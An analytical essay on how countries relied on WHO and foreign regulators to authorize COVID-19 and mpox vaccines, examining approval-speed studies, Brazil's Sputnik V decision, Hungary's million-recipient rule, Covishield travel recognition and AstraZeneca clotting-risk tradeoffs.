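Seventy percent of the countries had cleared the vaccine in just over two weeks, and most of those had done so within one week. The whole chain of approvals for a poorer country normally took years.

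Rodriguez, who led WHO's vaccine listing team, described the same result as more than 100 countries granting emergency authorizations within 15 days. That slightly overstates it, since 28 of the 101 only issued an import permit. Her figure also doesn't independently confirm the study, because several people who wrote it work in the WHO department that runs the listing. They had a reason to present the listing favorably, but they also had data that outsiders could not easily have collected.

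According to the study, seven WHO-listed vaccines had received 3,291 regulatory approvals across 183 countries and territories by 1 March 2022. One approval per vaccine in each place would give at most 1,281, so the total must include repeated decisions about the same vaccine. The study's count for the AstraZeneca vaccine, 1,485 clearances in 142 countries and territories, explicitly includes both first authorizations and later changes.

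By October 2021 WHO had handled more than 152 of these later changes to listed vaccines, covering clinical information, manufacturing, labels and packaging. A new factory or a longer shelf life could mean more paperwork in every country that used the vaccine. A high count of approvals therefore shows how much regulators had to process, but is weak evidence of how quickly each country first allowed the vaccine.

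### Were richer countries slower?

Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues also conclude that richer countries and more mature regulators took longer. They ranked countries by income and by regulatory maturity, then compared each ranking with how long the countries took to approve the AstraZeneca vaccine. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings have no tendency to rise or fall together, was 0.36 for income and 0.51 for maturity.

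These correlations are less informative than they look because the measure of speed is not a number of days. It is a scale with six steps:

1. The country needs only an import permit.
2. It approved the vaccine after 2 days.
3. It approved it after 7 days.
4. It approved it after 15 days.
5. It has not approved it but relies on an expedited pathway.
6. It has not approved it and relies on no such pathway.

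The top step of the scale is a procedure, the import permit, rather than a length of time. Countries with weak regulators were more likely to use import permits, so part of the conclusion follows from how the scale is defined. The bottom step ranks every country that had not approved the vaccine as slower than every country that had, but a government might have held off for reasons unrelated to its regulator's speed, such as waiting for a delivery date or preferring another vaccine.

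Another problem is that the study does not explain how it ranked countries that authorized the vaccine before WHO listed it. It counts days from the listing on 15 February 2021, but Britain had authorized the AstraZeneca vaccine on 30 December 2020 and the EU on 29 January 2021.

Its table of routes also does not match its text. The table covers all of WHO's regions and lists 27 countries that used import permits, 71 that approved through reliance, 21 that had not yet approved but used an expedited route, and 34 that approved after their own or a regional review. These add up to 153, but the text describes 145. The text gives 28 import-permit countries and 101 clearances, while the table has 27 import-permit countries and its first two groups add up to 98. The table omits the 23 countries with neither an approval nor an expedited pathway.

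The 34 countries that the table groups under own or regional reviews are all in Europe, but India's regulator and several in the Americas also reviewed their first vaccines themselves. These regulators may be among the 41 missing from the table. The study acknowledges that some countries did not respond and that some data came from the regulators themselves, so small mismatches are to be expected. The finding that about a hundred countries moved within 15 days still holds, but the exact split between routes is less reliable.

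The general claim about rich countries has some support from Patel and colleagues, who did count days. They compared review times for the Pfizer vaccine with the company's usual approval times for new medicines and vaccines in the same places:

| Group | Approvals | Median days, COVID-19 vaccine | Median days, normally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa and the Middle East | 22 | 12.5 | 390 |
| Asia | 16 | 13 | 660 |
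| Eurasia | 14 | 7.5 | 210 |
| Latin America | 14 | 15 | 540 |
| EU and European Economic Area | 1 | 21 | 432 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 55 | 210 |
| United States (emergency authorization) | 1 | 21 | 365 |
| Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand | 4 | 95.5 | 352.5 |
| All | 73 | 13 | 450 |

Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand were the slowest group, and Patel and colleagues suggest this may be because these countries did independent reviews. Wealth explains less of the delay. Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, took 10 days, according to Suphap and colleagues, and its rules allowed it to rely on several foreign regulators.

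### Did reliance cause the speed?

Reliance can't be credited with the whole drop in the median from 450 days to 13, even though 62 of the 73 approvals used it, because the two medians cover different kinds of decision. The 450-day median comes from a mix of vaccines, biological products and chemical drugs that went through standard approval. Most of the COVID-19 decisions were emergency or conditional authorizations, which require less evidence. In the United States, the same vaccine took 21 days to get an emergency authorization and 97 to get a full licence.

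These approval times also leave out work done before the formal application, so a regulator that starts its review early will look very fast. The EU's 21 days began on 30 November 2020, but the EMA had been reviewing Pfizer's data since early October. For the same British decision, one study gives 55 days and the other gives 62.

Regulators also relaxed or waived many routine requirements. Of the countries with data, 68 of 71 relaxed their rules on labels and packaging, 60 of 61 relaxed local manufacturing-data requirements, and 20 of 28 waived local batch testing or samples. Many also had to create a legal route for authorization. Patel and colleagues report that 52 of 65 countries had no procedure for emergency or conditional authorization before the pandemic.

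To separate these influences, Patel and colleagues ran a regression on the percentage by which each country cut its usual review time. Countries that used reliance cut their review times by about 11 percentage points more than those that did not (95% confidence interval: 7 to 15 points). For a country that normally took 450 days, 11 points would be about 50 days. Flexible labelling was associated with a cut of about 6 points.

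That is weak evidence for reliance. Only 11 approvals did not use reliance, and they probably include the slow independent reviews in rich countries, so the regression may largely be comparing those countries with everyone else. The estimated effect of reliance was close to zero within Asia and within Europe. Patel and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and their employer would benefit if regulators kept these shortcuts after the pandemic.

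Suphap and colleagues found a bigger gap, with emergency authorizations of the Pfizer vaccine taking an average of 39.5 days without reliance or recognition and 15.7 days with either. But 39.5 is exactly the average of two times in their table, 21 days for the United States and 58 days for Japan. For temporary authorizations, the lower figure of 10 days matches Singapore's time alone. With so few countries, one unusually slow regulator can account for most of the difference.

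The strongest evidence that countries could act quickly without reliance comes from Latin America. By 16 April 2021, 18 countries in the region had issued 56 authorizations for ten vaccines. Public records show that 25 used formal reliance and 12 did not depend on an earlier foreign decision, but the route for the other 19 is not recorded. Where the start and end dates are known, the median review took 16 days with reliance and 17 days without it. A new medicine in the region normally took about 420 days.

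Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues argue that reliance sped up approvals, citing the region's high share of reliance decisions (45%). That share shows that reliance was common, but the one-day difference in review times gives little reason to think it was faster.

Still, both dates are known for only 25 of the 56 authorizations, in 11 countries, and each of the two medians is based on even fewer. The overall median was 15 days, below the two groups' medians of 16 and 17, so the authorizations whose route is unknown must have been at least as fast. If many of those were undocumented reliance decisions, the true advantage of reliance is larger than one day.

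The two groups of regulators also differed in competence. All 12 independent decisions came from the region's reference regulators, the agencies that the Pan American Health Organization rates as most competent. Less advanced regulators used reliance in every decision whose route is known. The data therefore show that Latin America's strongest agencies could review a vaccine in about 17 days, but not how long the weaker ones would have needed.

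Even the reviews labeled independent may not have been fully independent. By early 2021 a Latin American reviewer would have known that Britain, the United States and the EU had authorized the Pfizer vaccine, which could have made it easier to stop asking questions. ICMRA noted that regulators may use foreign reports to support a review even when they do not shorten it. Strong agencies could also move quickly by putting other applications aside. If reviewers spent January on COVID-19 vaccines, a cancer drug may have waited until March, and these figures would not include that delay.

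ICMRA concluded in July 2021 that how much reliance contributed to the pandemic response was "not fully known", except in WHO's case. That judgement still seems right for well-equipped regulators. They moved faster mainly because they used the emergency standard, got data early and gave the reviews priority. Reliance probably reduced their workload more than it shortened their reviews.

Without reliance, a country with few reviewers and no dossier would realistically have waited a long time or let the vaccine in without any serious assessment, rather than completing a careful review in 17 days. Reliance probably had its largest effect in these countries. It allowed far more governments to make a defensible decision within weeks, even if it barely shortened reviews in countries that could have managed alone.

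### When permission was not the obstacle

WHO listed the AstraZeneca vaccine 47 days after Britain authorized it and 43 days after India did. The 91 fastest countries then took a week or less to act on the listing. They therefore spent longer waiting for WHO's decision than acting on it, and they still had to wait for doses, without which fast authorization made no difference.

After the early mismatch between COVAX's orders and the approved vaccines, supply was usually a bigger problem than approval. By September 2021, every African country had approved at least one vaccine, but many still had very little of it. "The problem is not registration," Lumpkin told the conference that month, complaining that people assume regulators are to blame for shortages. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues note that most low- and middle-income countries approved vaccines faster but vaccinated fewer people,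 because of limited supply, difficult geography and weak delivery systems.

India is the clearest example because its government had removed almost every regulatory delay. On 10 June 2021, eight weeks after the new rule, Fortune (2021) reported that Russia's Sputnik V was the only foreign-made vaccine India had approved. Even that approval did not come through the new route, because Russia's regulator was not on India's list of trusted authorities and WHO had not listed the vaccine.

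The regulator authorized Moderna's vaccine later in June. *Legal wrangles hold up U.S. vaccine donations to India* (Arora and Das, 2021) reports that no doses had arrived by 28 July. The United States was ready to donate some through COVAX, and had already sent millions of doses to countries such as Bangladesh, Bhutan and South Korea. But the manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, COVAX required it, and India would not grant it. India's own producers had no such protection, and the Serum Institute had told the government that any indemnity for foreign companies should cover Indian ones too. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson had not formally applied under the new rule. By then, 47% of Indian adults had received at least one dose, but only 10% had received two.

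The shortage then eased as India's monthly output rose. It had tripled since April and was due to reach 300 million doses in October (Arora, Das and Ahmed, 2021). The American vaccines cost several times as much as Covishield and needed ultra-cold storage that much of the country lacked. In September, government sources said that India would not buy them, and one asked, "Why should we take on their conditions?" (Gulf Times, *India not to buy Pfizer and Moderna vaccines*). More than six months after the April announcement, The Wire Science still described a deadlock over indemnity.

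India's promise to decide in three working days therefore made almost no difference to the supply of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. It may have helped India's bargaining position, since the manufacturers could no longer blame a local trial, but permission to import a product is of little use when the buyer and seller cannot agree on terms. The rule is also hard to judge as a safety measure, because no doses arrived to show whether watching the first 100 recipients or running a bridging trial afterwards would have worked.

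### Mpox in 2024: waiting for WHO

The 2024 mpox outbreak was the opposite case, in which rich countries had already approved a vaccine but WHO had not yet acted. Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox. In 2019, the United States licensed the Danish company Bavarian Nordic's vaccine against both diseases. The EU extended its approval to mpox in July 2022, during an earlier international outbreak, and rich countries used the vaccine widely that year.

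WHO had neither prequalified nor listed Bavarian Nordic's mpox vaccine when a new wave of the disease spread through the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours in 2024. This delayed large purchases by Gavi and UNICEF, which depended on WHO's assessment. WHO invited manufacturers to submit dossiers for emergency listing on 9 August and declared an international emergency on 14 August. It prequalified the vaccine on 13 September, relying on the EMA's review.

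Once WHO had asked for the data, it took about five weeks to reach a decision. The much longer delay was the two years after the EU's approval, when no WHO assessment reached a conclusion. The dates show that a buyer's rule can make everyone wait for advice that is formally optional, though not whether WHO, the manufacturer or the buyers should have moved first. Gavi could probably have started buying based on the European approval if it had been under a rule like its 2022 COVAX terms.

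The Congolese regulator authorized the vaccine in June 2024, before WHO had invited any dossiers, but the first doses did not arrive until 5 September. They were a European donation, which could go ahead without WHO's decision, and vaccination began a month later. An earlier WHO assessment would have let the international agencies buy sooner. But as in India, the country still had no vaccine after its regulator had authorized one. Someone also had to pay for the doses, release them from another country's stockpile and get them to the clinics.

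## Whose approval counts

Governments that act on another body's decision have to choose which bodies to trust. For COVID-19 vaccines, most international buyers trusted WHO and a short list of regulators they called stringent. Brazil and Hungary wrote broader rules that could let in vaccines WHO had not listed. These choices affected which vaccines a country could get and, by mid-2021, whether vaccinated people could cross a border without a test or quarantine.

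### The stringent list

WHO and the Global Fund, which pays for medicines against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, wanted a simple way to decide whose approvals buyers could accept. They tied the label to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. Under WHO's definition, a regulator was stringent if it met one of these conditions before 23 October 2015:

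- It was an ICH member (the EU, the United States or Japan).
- It was an ICH observer (Canada or Switzerland).
- It had a binding mutual recognition agreement with a member (Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway).

That made 36 countries, including Britain, which was then in the EU. ICH changed its structure around that time and began to admit more countries. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that these changes led WHO to propose a new definition. In the meantime, WHO kept the old membership.

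COVAX accepted a list of stringent regulatory authorities that WHO had identified and could amend. The Asian Development Bank used the same list for its vaccine loans. According to a presentation by Rhee, the bank would finance any vaccine that COVAX had selected, that WHO had prequalified or listed, or that one of these authorities had authorized. The World Bank planned a stricter test. In October 2020, WHO (2020) told countries that World Bank money would require either WHO prequalification plus approval from one stringent authority, or approvals from three stringent authorities in three regions.

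Critics objected that the "stringent" label was based on membership in a group of rich countries in 2015, and that nobody had measured the members' competence. Liechtenstein counted as stringent, while South Korea and Singapore did not, though WHO later put Singapore's regulator at its top maturity level. Manufacturers in countries outside the group also had fewer ways to reach buyers. A presentation by Mubangizi (2023) lists direct reliance on a stringent authority as a possible route under COVAX, alongside WHO's own listing. A vaccine approved only in India or China had to wait for WHO to list it.

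The label was still a reasonable rough guide. The large agencies on the list had reviewed new vaccines for decades, and several published detailed reports that others could check. Regulators also applied a similar test to each other. ICMRA found that most of its members that could rely on a foreign agency required that agency to have a comparable or equivalent system. In practice, a regulator most easily sees its own standards in agencies it already works with, so this test can reflect familiarity as well as quality.

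WHO could answer part of the criticism by pointing to its own practice. The Center for Global Development counted 22 national regulators overseeing prequalified vaccines, ten of which were not stringent authorities. WHO required such a regulator to be "functional," meaning able to oversee the vaccine throughout its life, and also did its own review. The Center warned that each additional regulator makes it harder for WHO to be sure they are all doing their job. COVAX's regulatory advisory group also included members from Argentina, Brazil, Ghana and Singapore, according to WHO's *Technical Brief* (2021).

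WHO largely accepted the criticism of the label, which it replaced with "WHO-Listed Authority," a status that a regulator earns through an assessment of its performance. WHO's July 2025 list gives the products and functions for which each regulator has qualified (WHO, 2025). Austria's agency, for example, is listed for medicines and for tasks such as marketing authorization and inspection.

### Sputnik V and its 61 approvals

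Russia registered Sputnik V in August 2020, before the vaccine's large trial had begun. The Gamaleya Institute, a state research centre in Moscow, developed it, and the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund sold it abroad. A paper in *The Lancet* in February 2021 reported 91.6% efficacy. *Entities behind Sputnik V question Anvisa's decision* (Valente, 2021) reported that by late April the developer was citing approvals by 61 national regulators. WHO had not listed the vaccine, and neither the EMA nor the FDA had authorized it.

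Sputnik V was one of the best-supported vaccines in the world by number of approvals. Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, tried to find out what those approvals were based on.

Brazil's Congress had made Sputnik V eligible for import in March. The new law, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 14.124, de 10 de março de 2021* (2021), allowed exceptional imports of vaccines that Anvisa had not licensed if a listed foreign regulator had authorized them. Congress had extended an earlier, shorter list, adding Russia, India and Argentina among others. The final version named eleven authorities:

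- the United States, Canada and Argentina
- the EU, Britain and Russia
- Japan, China, India, South Korea and Australia

It also admitted other regulators certified at maturity level 4, though it did not require the eleven to meet that standard.

A listed regulator had to approve the vaccine, and its technical report had to show that the vaccine met international standards of quality, efficacy and safety. Anvisa had seven working days to decide if it had a report, and up to 30 days if it did not.

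Ten states asked to import a total of 29.6 million doses. On 26 April, Anvisa's board unanimously refused. Campos (2021), in *Voto nº 120/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA*, the opinion of the director in charge of the case, explains that the states had sent Russia's registration certificate but no report to support it. With the report, Anvisa would only have checked whether it showed that the vaccine met the standards. Without it, Anvisa looked for a substitute and wrote to the regulators that had approved the vaccine. These were some of the results:

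| Country | What Anvisa received |
| --- | --- |
| Russia | No substantive answer from the regulator; a health ministry letter, sent on by three states, gave conclusions without data |
| Mexico and Angola | A refusal, on grounds of confidentiality |
| Philippines | A reply that there was no assessment report |
| India | A description of the evidence, including studies of 1,600 people in India, but no meeting |
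| Argentina | A short account of a visit to Moscow and of the company's documents, with no technical opinion |

Anvisa concluded that it already had far more technical information than Argentina's regulator, because the company had applied separately for emergency use in Brazil. Anvisa also asked Brazil's embassies how other countries were using the vaccine. At least 23 of the countries they checked had not started using it.

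### Why Brazil refused

The missing report was a sufficient legal reason to refuse, but Anvisa also found serious problems in the company's file. The company had submitted characterization data on only one development batch of the active substance, and Anvisa considered the tests insufficient to assess the product's full profile. The company also had not shown that doses made at commercial scale matched those used in the trial, so the published efficacy might not apply to the doses Brazil would receive. Anvisa could not tell whether the trial had used a standard procedure to identify COVID-19 cases. The trial also had not paid special attention to certain serious side effects, including blood clots, that were a concern with similar vaccines.

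Inspectors travelled to Russia to visit the factories. They also asked to see the Gamaleya Institute, which did all the quality testing of the finished vaccine, but the investment fund told them there was no time to arrange permits.

The most public dispute was over the viruses in the vaccine. Sputnik V uses two adenoviruses, relatives of common cold viruses, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body. The developer altered them so they could not reproduce, but they can regain that ability during manufacture. Anvisa said one of the two had done so, and that the company had not studied what the reproducing virus would do in the body.

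Agência Brasil's *Anvisa* (2021) reported a rate of reproducing viruses 300 times the FDA's highest permitted level. Based on the numbers in Campos's opinion, this figure appears to compare two limits rather than measure what was in the vaccine. The company's specification allowed 1,000 reproducing viruses in a dose of 100 billion particles. The FDA's guidance for gene therapies allows one per 30 billion, or about 3.3 in a dose of that size, so the company's limit was about 300 times the FDA's.

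The developer denied that any reproducing virus had been found. It cited its March letter to Anvisa, quoted by Brasil de Fato, which said release tests had found none in any batch. It also accused Anvisa of spreading false information without testing the vaccine. Anvisa's head, Antonio Barra Torres, replied that the agency had based its conclusion on the developer's own documents, according to The Moscow Times (2021).

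Laboratory tests of the batches meant for Brazil could have shown which side was right about those doses, but the refusal did not depend on the result. A specification that allows virus that can reproduce needs supporting safety studies, and Anvisa had received none.

The developer also called the decision political, according to DW's *Brazil regulator rejects Russia's Sputnik vaccine* (2021). The complaint had some basis, because the US health department had acknowledged in an official report that its staff tried to persuade Brazil to reject the vaccine. But American pressure could not explain why the file lacked a Russian assessment report, or why Anvisa's inspectors could not visit the laboratory.

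Some of Anvisa's supporting arguments were weak. Campos noted that Sputnik V accounted for 57% of the doses given in Argentina by mid-March and 92% of the side-effect reports, but he admitted that interpreting these figures would also require knowing the recipients' ages and illnesses. He also cited high infection rates in Hungary, which used the vaccine, although infections can rise for many reasons while a country is still vaccinating.

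The developer's best-known argument, the 61 approvals, is much weaker given another of its claims. According to The Brazilian Report, the developer said it had given Anvisa much more information than the other countries had used for their approvals. If so, those approvals were based on less information than the file Anvisa found inadequate, and their number could not fill the gaps in that file.

Slovakia also raised the possibility that the approvals might not all cover the same product. According to Campos's opinion, the country's medicines regulator was missing about 80% of the data it needed and could not compare the batches used in different studies and countries. The regulator reportedly told the newspaper *Denník N* that the vaccines used in more than 40 countries shared only a name. The developer disputed this account, and Slovakia started using Sputnik V in June. Still, a country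 that relies on a foreign approval needs to know that it will receive the product the foreign regulator assessed.

### What changed Brazil's decision

In late May, four states finally sent Russia's technical report. A group of northeastern states also offered to have every batch tested, monitor side effects and study how well the vaccine worked. On 4 June, Campos (2021) recommended conditional approval in *Voto nº 163/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA*. Anvisa's board agreed, limiting the first imports to enough doses for 1% of each state's population. A Gazeta do Acre's *Covid-19* (2021) notes that the agency used the same law to allow conditional imports of India's Covaxin.

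Anvisa had therefore treated the law as a form of reliance rather than recognition. A listed regulator's approval made a vaccine eligible, but Anvisa still wanted to see how that regulator had reached its decision. Anvisa could be less demanding with WHO. Campos points out that Brazil already imported vaccines through the Pan American Health Organization's purchasing fund on the basis of WHO prequalification, without reviewing their quality, safety and efficacy itself.

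WHO's own assessment of Sputnik V stalled. In September 2021, a Pan American Health Organization official said WHO had suspended it because inspectors found that a Russian plant did not follow good manufacturing practice. The following month, WHO said that legal arrangements with the manufacturer were also unfinished. The August 2023 status table in WHO (2023) shows that the process had restarted but gives no date for a decision. WHO had still not listed the vaccine in May 2024.

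### Hungary's million-person rule

Hungary chose a much simpler test. A government decree of January 2021 allowed a vaccine to be used without an examination by the Hungarian medicines regulator if at least a million people worldwide had received it. EU deliveries were slow at the time, and the government wanted to buy from China. It authorized the Sinopharm vaccine almost immediately. Hungary's regulator had authorized Sputnik V a week earlier. With both vaccines, the country soon became one of the fastest vaccinators in the EU.

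Use by a million people can reveal much about a vaccine's safety, but only if someone records what happens to them. A million recipients would produce about 20 cases of the clotting syndrome at the rate mentioned earlier, about 2 per 100,000. Doctors would have to recognize these cases and report them to an authority that published the numbers. Campos's first opinion suggests that this was often not happening with Sputnik V. The United Arab Emirates had published nothing on side effects, and only 367 of the more than 440,000 reports on COVID-19 vaccines in WHO's global database were about Sputnik V. Argentina's reports were missing from the database.

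A count of recipients also gives no direct evidence that the vaccine prevents disease or that another factory will make it properly. Hungary's rule was most useful for ruling out common, immediate harms and helped least with the problems that worried Anvisa.

The rules gave different results for the same vaccines. This was the position at the end of June 2021:

| Rule | Sputnik V | Sinopharm | Covishield |
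| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVAX: WHO approval or a stringent authority | No | Yes, after WHO listed it in May | Yes, after WHO listed it in February |
| India: WHO listing, or US, EU, British or Japanese authorization | No | Yes, after WHO listed it in May | Not needed, as India made and had authorized it |
| Brazil: a listed regulator's authorization, with a technical report | Eligible through Russia; refused in April, allowed with conditions in June | Eligible through China, with a report | Eligible through India, with a report |
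| Hungary: at least a million recipients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lists like these also have to specify exactly which body's approval counts. A rule that accepted any EU country's regulator would have admitted Sputnik V and Sinopharm, because Hungary, an EU member, had approved both. Brazil's law avoided this by naming the EMA.

### How the Chinese vaccines got onto WHO's list

WHO listed Sinopharm's vaccine on 7 May 2021 and Sinovac's on 1 June. The EMA and the FDA had not authorized either vaccine, and China's regulator was not on the list of stringent regulators. WHO therefore reviewed the data itself and sent inspectors to the factories, though its experts had little evidence on how well the vaccines protected older people.

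WHO's listings of Chinese vaccines are the best evidence against the claim that only rich countries' vaccines could get its approval. Like Sputnik V's manufacturer, the Chinese manufacturers came from outside that group, but WHO listed their vaccines after they gave it the data and access it needed.

The full review may have delayed them. China approved Sinopharm's vaccine at the end of December 2020, more than four months before WHO listed it, whereas WHO listed the Janssen vaccine one day after the EU authorized it. But WHO listed Moderna's vaccine on 30 April, nearly four months after the EU authorized it on 6 January. The timing therefore depends heavily on when a company files and how complete its data are, and the dates alone can't show how much delay came from lacking a stringent authority's approval.

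### Covishield at the EU's border

A WHO listing did not guarantee that other countries would accept a vaccine. On 1 July 2021 the EU introduced its digital COVID certificate, a common proof of vaccination, testing or recovery. A member state that dropped travel restrictions for vaccinated people had to do so for anyone who had received a vaccine with an EU-wide marketing authorization. It could choose whether to accept other WHO-listed vaccines.

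Covishield, the Serum Institute's version of the AstraZeneca vaccine, was only in the optional group, although COVAX had sent it to many African countries. People vaccinated with AstraZeneca's European version had a right to equal treatment across the EU, but each member state decided whether to accept Covishield.

The EU's legal position was that it had never authorized Covishield. The EMA said that it had received no application, that manufacturing differences could affect the vaccine, and that EU law requires an assessment of each production site and process. WHO had likewise listed the two companies' versions separately.

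On 28 June, the African Union Commission and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention objected that the rules threatened equal treatment for people vaccinated through COVAX, a programme the EU itself supported. On 1 July, COVAX's leaders warned that accepting only some WHO-listed vaccines would create a two-tier system and widen the global divide. They asked governments to recognize everyone who had received a vaccine WHO considered safe and effective.

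The EU had a good argument about selling Covishield in Europe, but a much weaker one about travellers. Border officials only needed to know whether the vaccine had probably protected a traveller, and WHO had already examined the evidence for that. Canada's regulator, a stringent authority by WHO's definition, had also authorized Covishield in February. The EU's rule allowed members to accept the vaccine, and Germany, Spain and several others did so by early July. France followed on 18 July.

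COVAX's recipients had relied on WHO, which the EU funded and worked with, but no agreement obliged the EU to treat the resulting vaccinations as equal to its own. The recipients could not have avoided this problem by studying WHO's assessment more carefully.

### When a trusted regulator changes

WHO's definition of a stringent authority depended on membership before October 2015, so a regulator could lose its best reviewers or come under political control and still count. Brazil's law had the same weakness, since it named the agencies and required no regular check of their work. The WHO-Listed Authority system is better in this respect because each listing has to be renewed, but renewals happen only at intervals, and an agency can lose key staff within weeks.

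The FDA is an important example because many acceptance rules name it. Its senior vaccine official, Peter Marks, resigned under pressure in March 2025 and, in his resignation letter, accused Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. of wanting misinformation confirmed. His departure gives other regulators a reason to look more closely at how the FDA reaches its decisions and whether these begin to differ from those of the EMA or Health Canada, though it does not prove that the agency's reviews have become unreliable. Under a rule that names the FDA, a country would keep accepting the agency's approvals in the meantime, whatever its own experts thought.

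The US withdrawal from WHO, which took effect in January 2026, could also lead the FDA to stop sharing its reports with WHO. WHO can start from another regulator's reports only if that regulator agrees to share them. Such agreements do not necessarily end when a country leaves, but if the FDA did stop sharing, WHO would have to start from another agency's work or do more of the review itself.

The 2023 status table shows that WHO had some protection against this during COVID-19. The table lists separate assessments of the EMA and FDA versions of both the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. European oversight could therefore continue for doses listed under the EMA, but doses from Pfizer's plants in Michigan and Kansas were listed under the FDA.

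The wording of an acceptance rule determines whether overly strict or overly lax regulators do more damage. Under a rule like India's or Brazil's, approval from any one listed regulator makes a vaccine eligible. Importers can use another agency's approval if one becomes too strict, but a poor product can get in if any agency becomes too lax, so the least demanding agency on the list effectively sets the standard. Brazil limited that danger by also asking for the technical report.

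The World Bank's proposed alternative, three approvals in three regions, protects better against one lax agency, but only if the three regulators have examined the evidence separately. It is also slower, because the third approval may take months.

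## Whether a judgement made elsewhere holds at home

A regulator weighs a vaccine's benefits and risks for a particular population at a particular time. Another country that adopts the regulator's conclusion also adopts its assumptions about how fast the virus is spreading, who is likely to die of it and which other vaccines are available. If those assumptions are false in the second country, the conclusion may be wrong there even though the regulator made no mistake.

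### Which findings travel

Some findings hold in every country that receives the doses. A well-made batch is as good in Kinshasa as in Copenhagen if it stays cold on the way. Countries can rely on inspectors' finding that a trial's staff kept accurate records, and on a laboratory's measurement of how well vaccinated people's antibodies block a variant. These are also the checks that most countries were least able to repeat.

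Other parts of the judgement depend on facts about the country:

- which variants are circulating
- how old people are, and how many have illnesses that make COVID-19 more dangerous
- how fast the virus is spreading
- which other vaccines the country can get, and when
- whether its clinics can store the vaccine
- whether its doctors can recognize, treat and report a rare harm

Efficacy figures are harder to classify. WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) of CoronaVac, made by the Chinese company Sinovac, reports efficacy against symptomatic disease of 51% in Brazil, 65% in Indonesia and 84% in Turkey. The Brazilian participants were health workers treating COVID-19 patients, while 90% of the Turkish participants came from the general population, and each trial defined a case differently. The results for hospitalization were much closer. No vaccinated participant in Brazil or Turkey needed hospital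 treatment for COVID-19, compared with ten people in the Brazilian placebo group and six in the Turkish one. A health minister elsewhere could therefore rely on the finding that CoronaVac kept people out of hospital with more confidence than on any single figure for symptomatic disease.

WHO divides its own work similarly. Its Emergency Use Listing covers the product, while a separate panel, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), advises on who should receive it and on what schedule. WHO published both the listing and the advice for the Sinopharm vaccine on 7 May 2021. WHO's *Interim recommendations for use of the inactivated COVID-19 vaccine BIBP* (2021), which is based on SAGE's work, puts health workers and older people first while doses are scarce. Countries then choose the next groups using their own epidemiological data.

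### South Africa and the Beta variant

South Africa paused its rollout of the AstraZeneca vaccine in early February 2021, days before WHO listed it. The results that prompted the pause had not yet been peer-reviewed, as Medical Design Sourcing noted.

They came from a trial of 2,026 HIV-negative adults in South Africa. Madhi and colleagues (2021) published the trial the following month in *Efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Covid-19 Vaccine against the B.1.351 Variant*. About half the participants received two doses of the vaccine, 21 to 35 days apart, and the rest a placebo, according to Physician's Weekly. The researchers counted cases of mild-to-moderate COVID-19 that began more than 14 days after the second dose, and found 23 among 717 people in the placebo group and 19 among 750 in the vaccine group.

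That gives an efficacy of 21.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from −49.9% to 59.8%. The vaccine might have prevented more than half of such illness or none of it. Beta, the variant then spreading in South Africa, caused 39 of the 42 cases. CIDRAP's *AstraZeneca vaccine doesn't prevent B1351 COVID in early trial* reported that, before Beta emerged, the same trial had shown 75% efficacy from two weeks after a single dose. The drop and laboratory tests both suggest that Beta reduced the vaccine's efficacy, though the interval around the 75% was also very wide (8.7% to 95.5%).

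The trial could not show whether the vaccine prevented severe disease, which mattered most to a country trying to keep its hospitals from filling up. All 42 cases were mild to moderate, partly because participants were unlikely to become severely ill, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2021). The researchers therefore had no severe cases to compare between the two groups.

The pause was therefore a gamble that a better vaccine would arrive soon enough for waiting to do little harm. Otherwise, South Africa was holding back doses that might still have kept older people alive. *Efficacy of the NVX-CoV2373 Covid-19 Vaccine Against the B.1.351 Variant* reported another South African trial, which showed that the Novavax vaccine could still provide some protection there. Among 2,684 people with no sign of earlier infection, 15 fell ill after the vaccine and 29 after the placebo,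 an efficacy of 49.4% (95% confidence interval 6.1% to 72.8%). The intervals for the two vaccines overlap too much to show that Novavax's was better.

WHO's listing did not contradict South Africa's decision to pause, because WHO was judging the vaccine for the whole world, including many places where the Beta variant was rare. The South African result depended more on the variant than on the country, so a neighbour with Beta could have relied on that result without running its own trial. A country without Beta had little reason to copy the pause.

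### One clotting risk, several decisions

In March 2021 several European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome, in which blood clots occur together with a low platelet count. On 7 April the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the vaccine was possibly the cause, and the EMA's *Assessment report* (2021) describes the further analysis that followed. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, also found a possible link after receiving 79 British reports by the end of March. Neither agency withdrew the vaccine.

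The risk of TTS does not depend on how much COVID-19 there is, but the benefit of vaccination does. To estimate the benefit, one can multiply the chance of infection by the chance that an infected person of a given age will need intensive care, and then by the share of those cases that the vaccine prevents. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) does this for Britain, assuming 80% protection over 16 weeks. The figures are per 100,000 people vaccinated:

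| Age | TTS cases | Intensive care admissions prevented, at an incidence of 2 per 10,000 | At 6 per 10,000 | At 20 per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

These figures imply that the two sides balance at an incidence of about 3 per 10,000 for people in their twenties and about 0.6 per 10,000 for people in their thirties. Britain's incidence in March was between those levels, at roughly 2 per 10,000.

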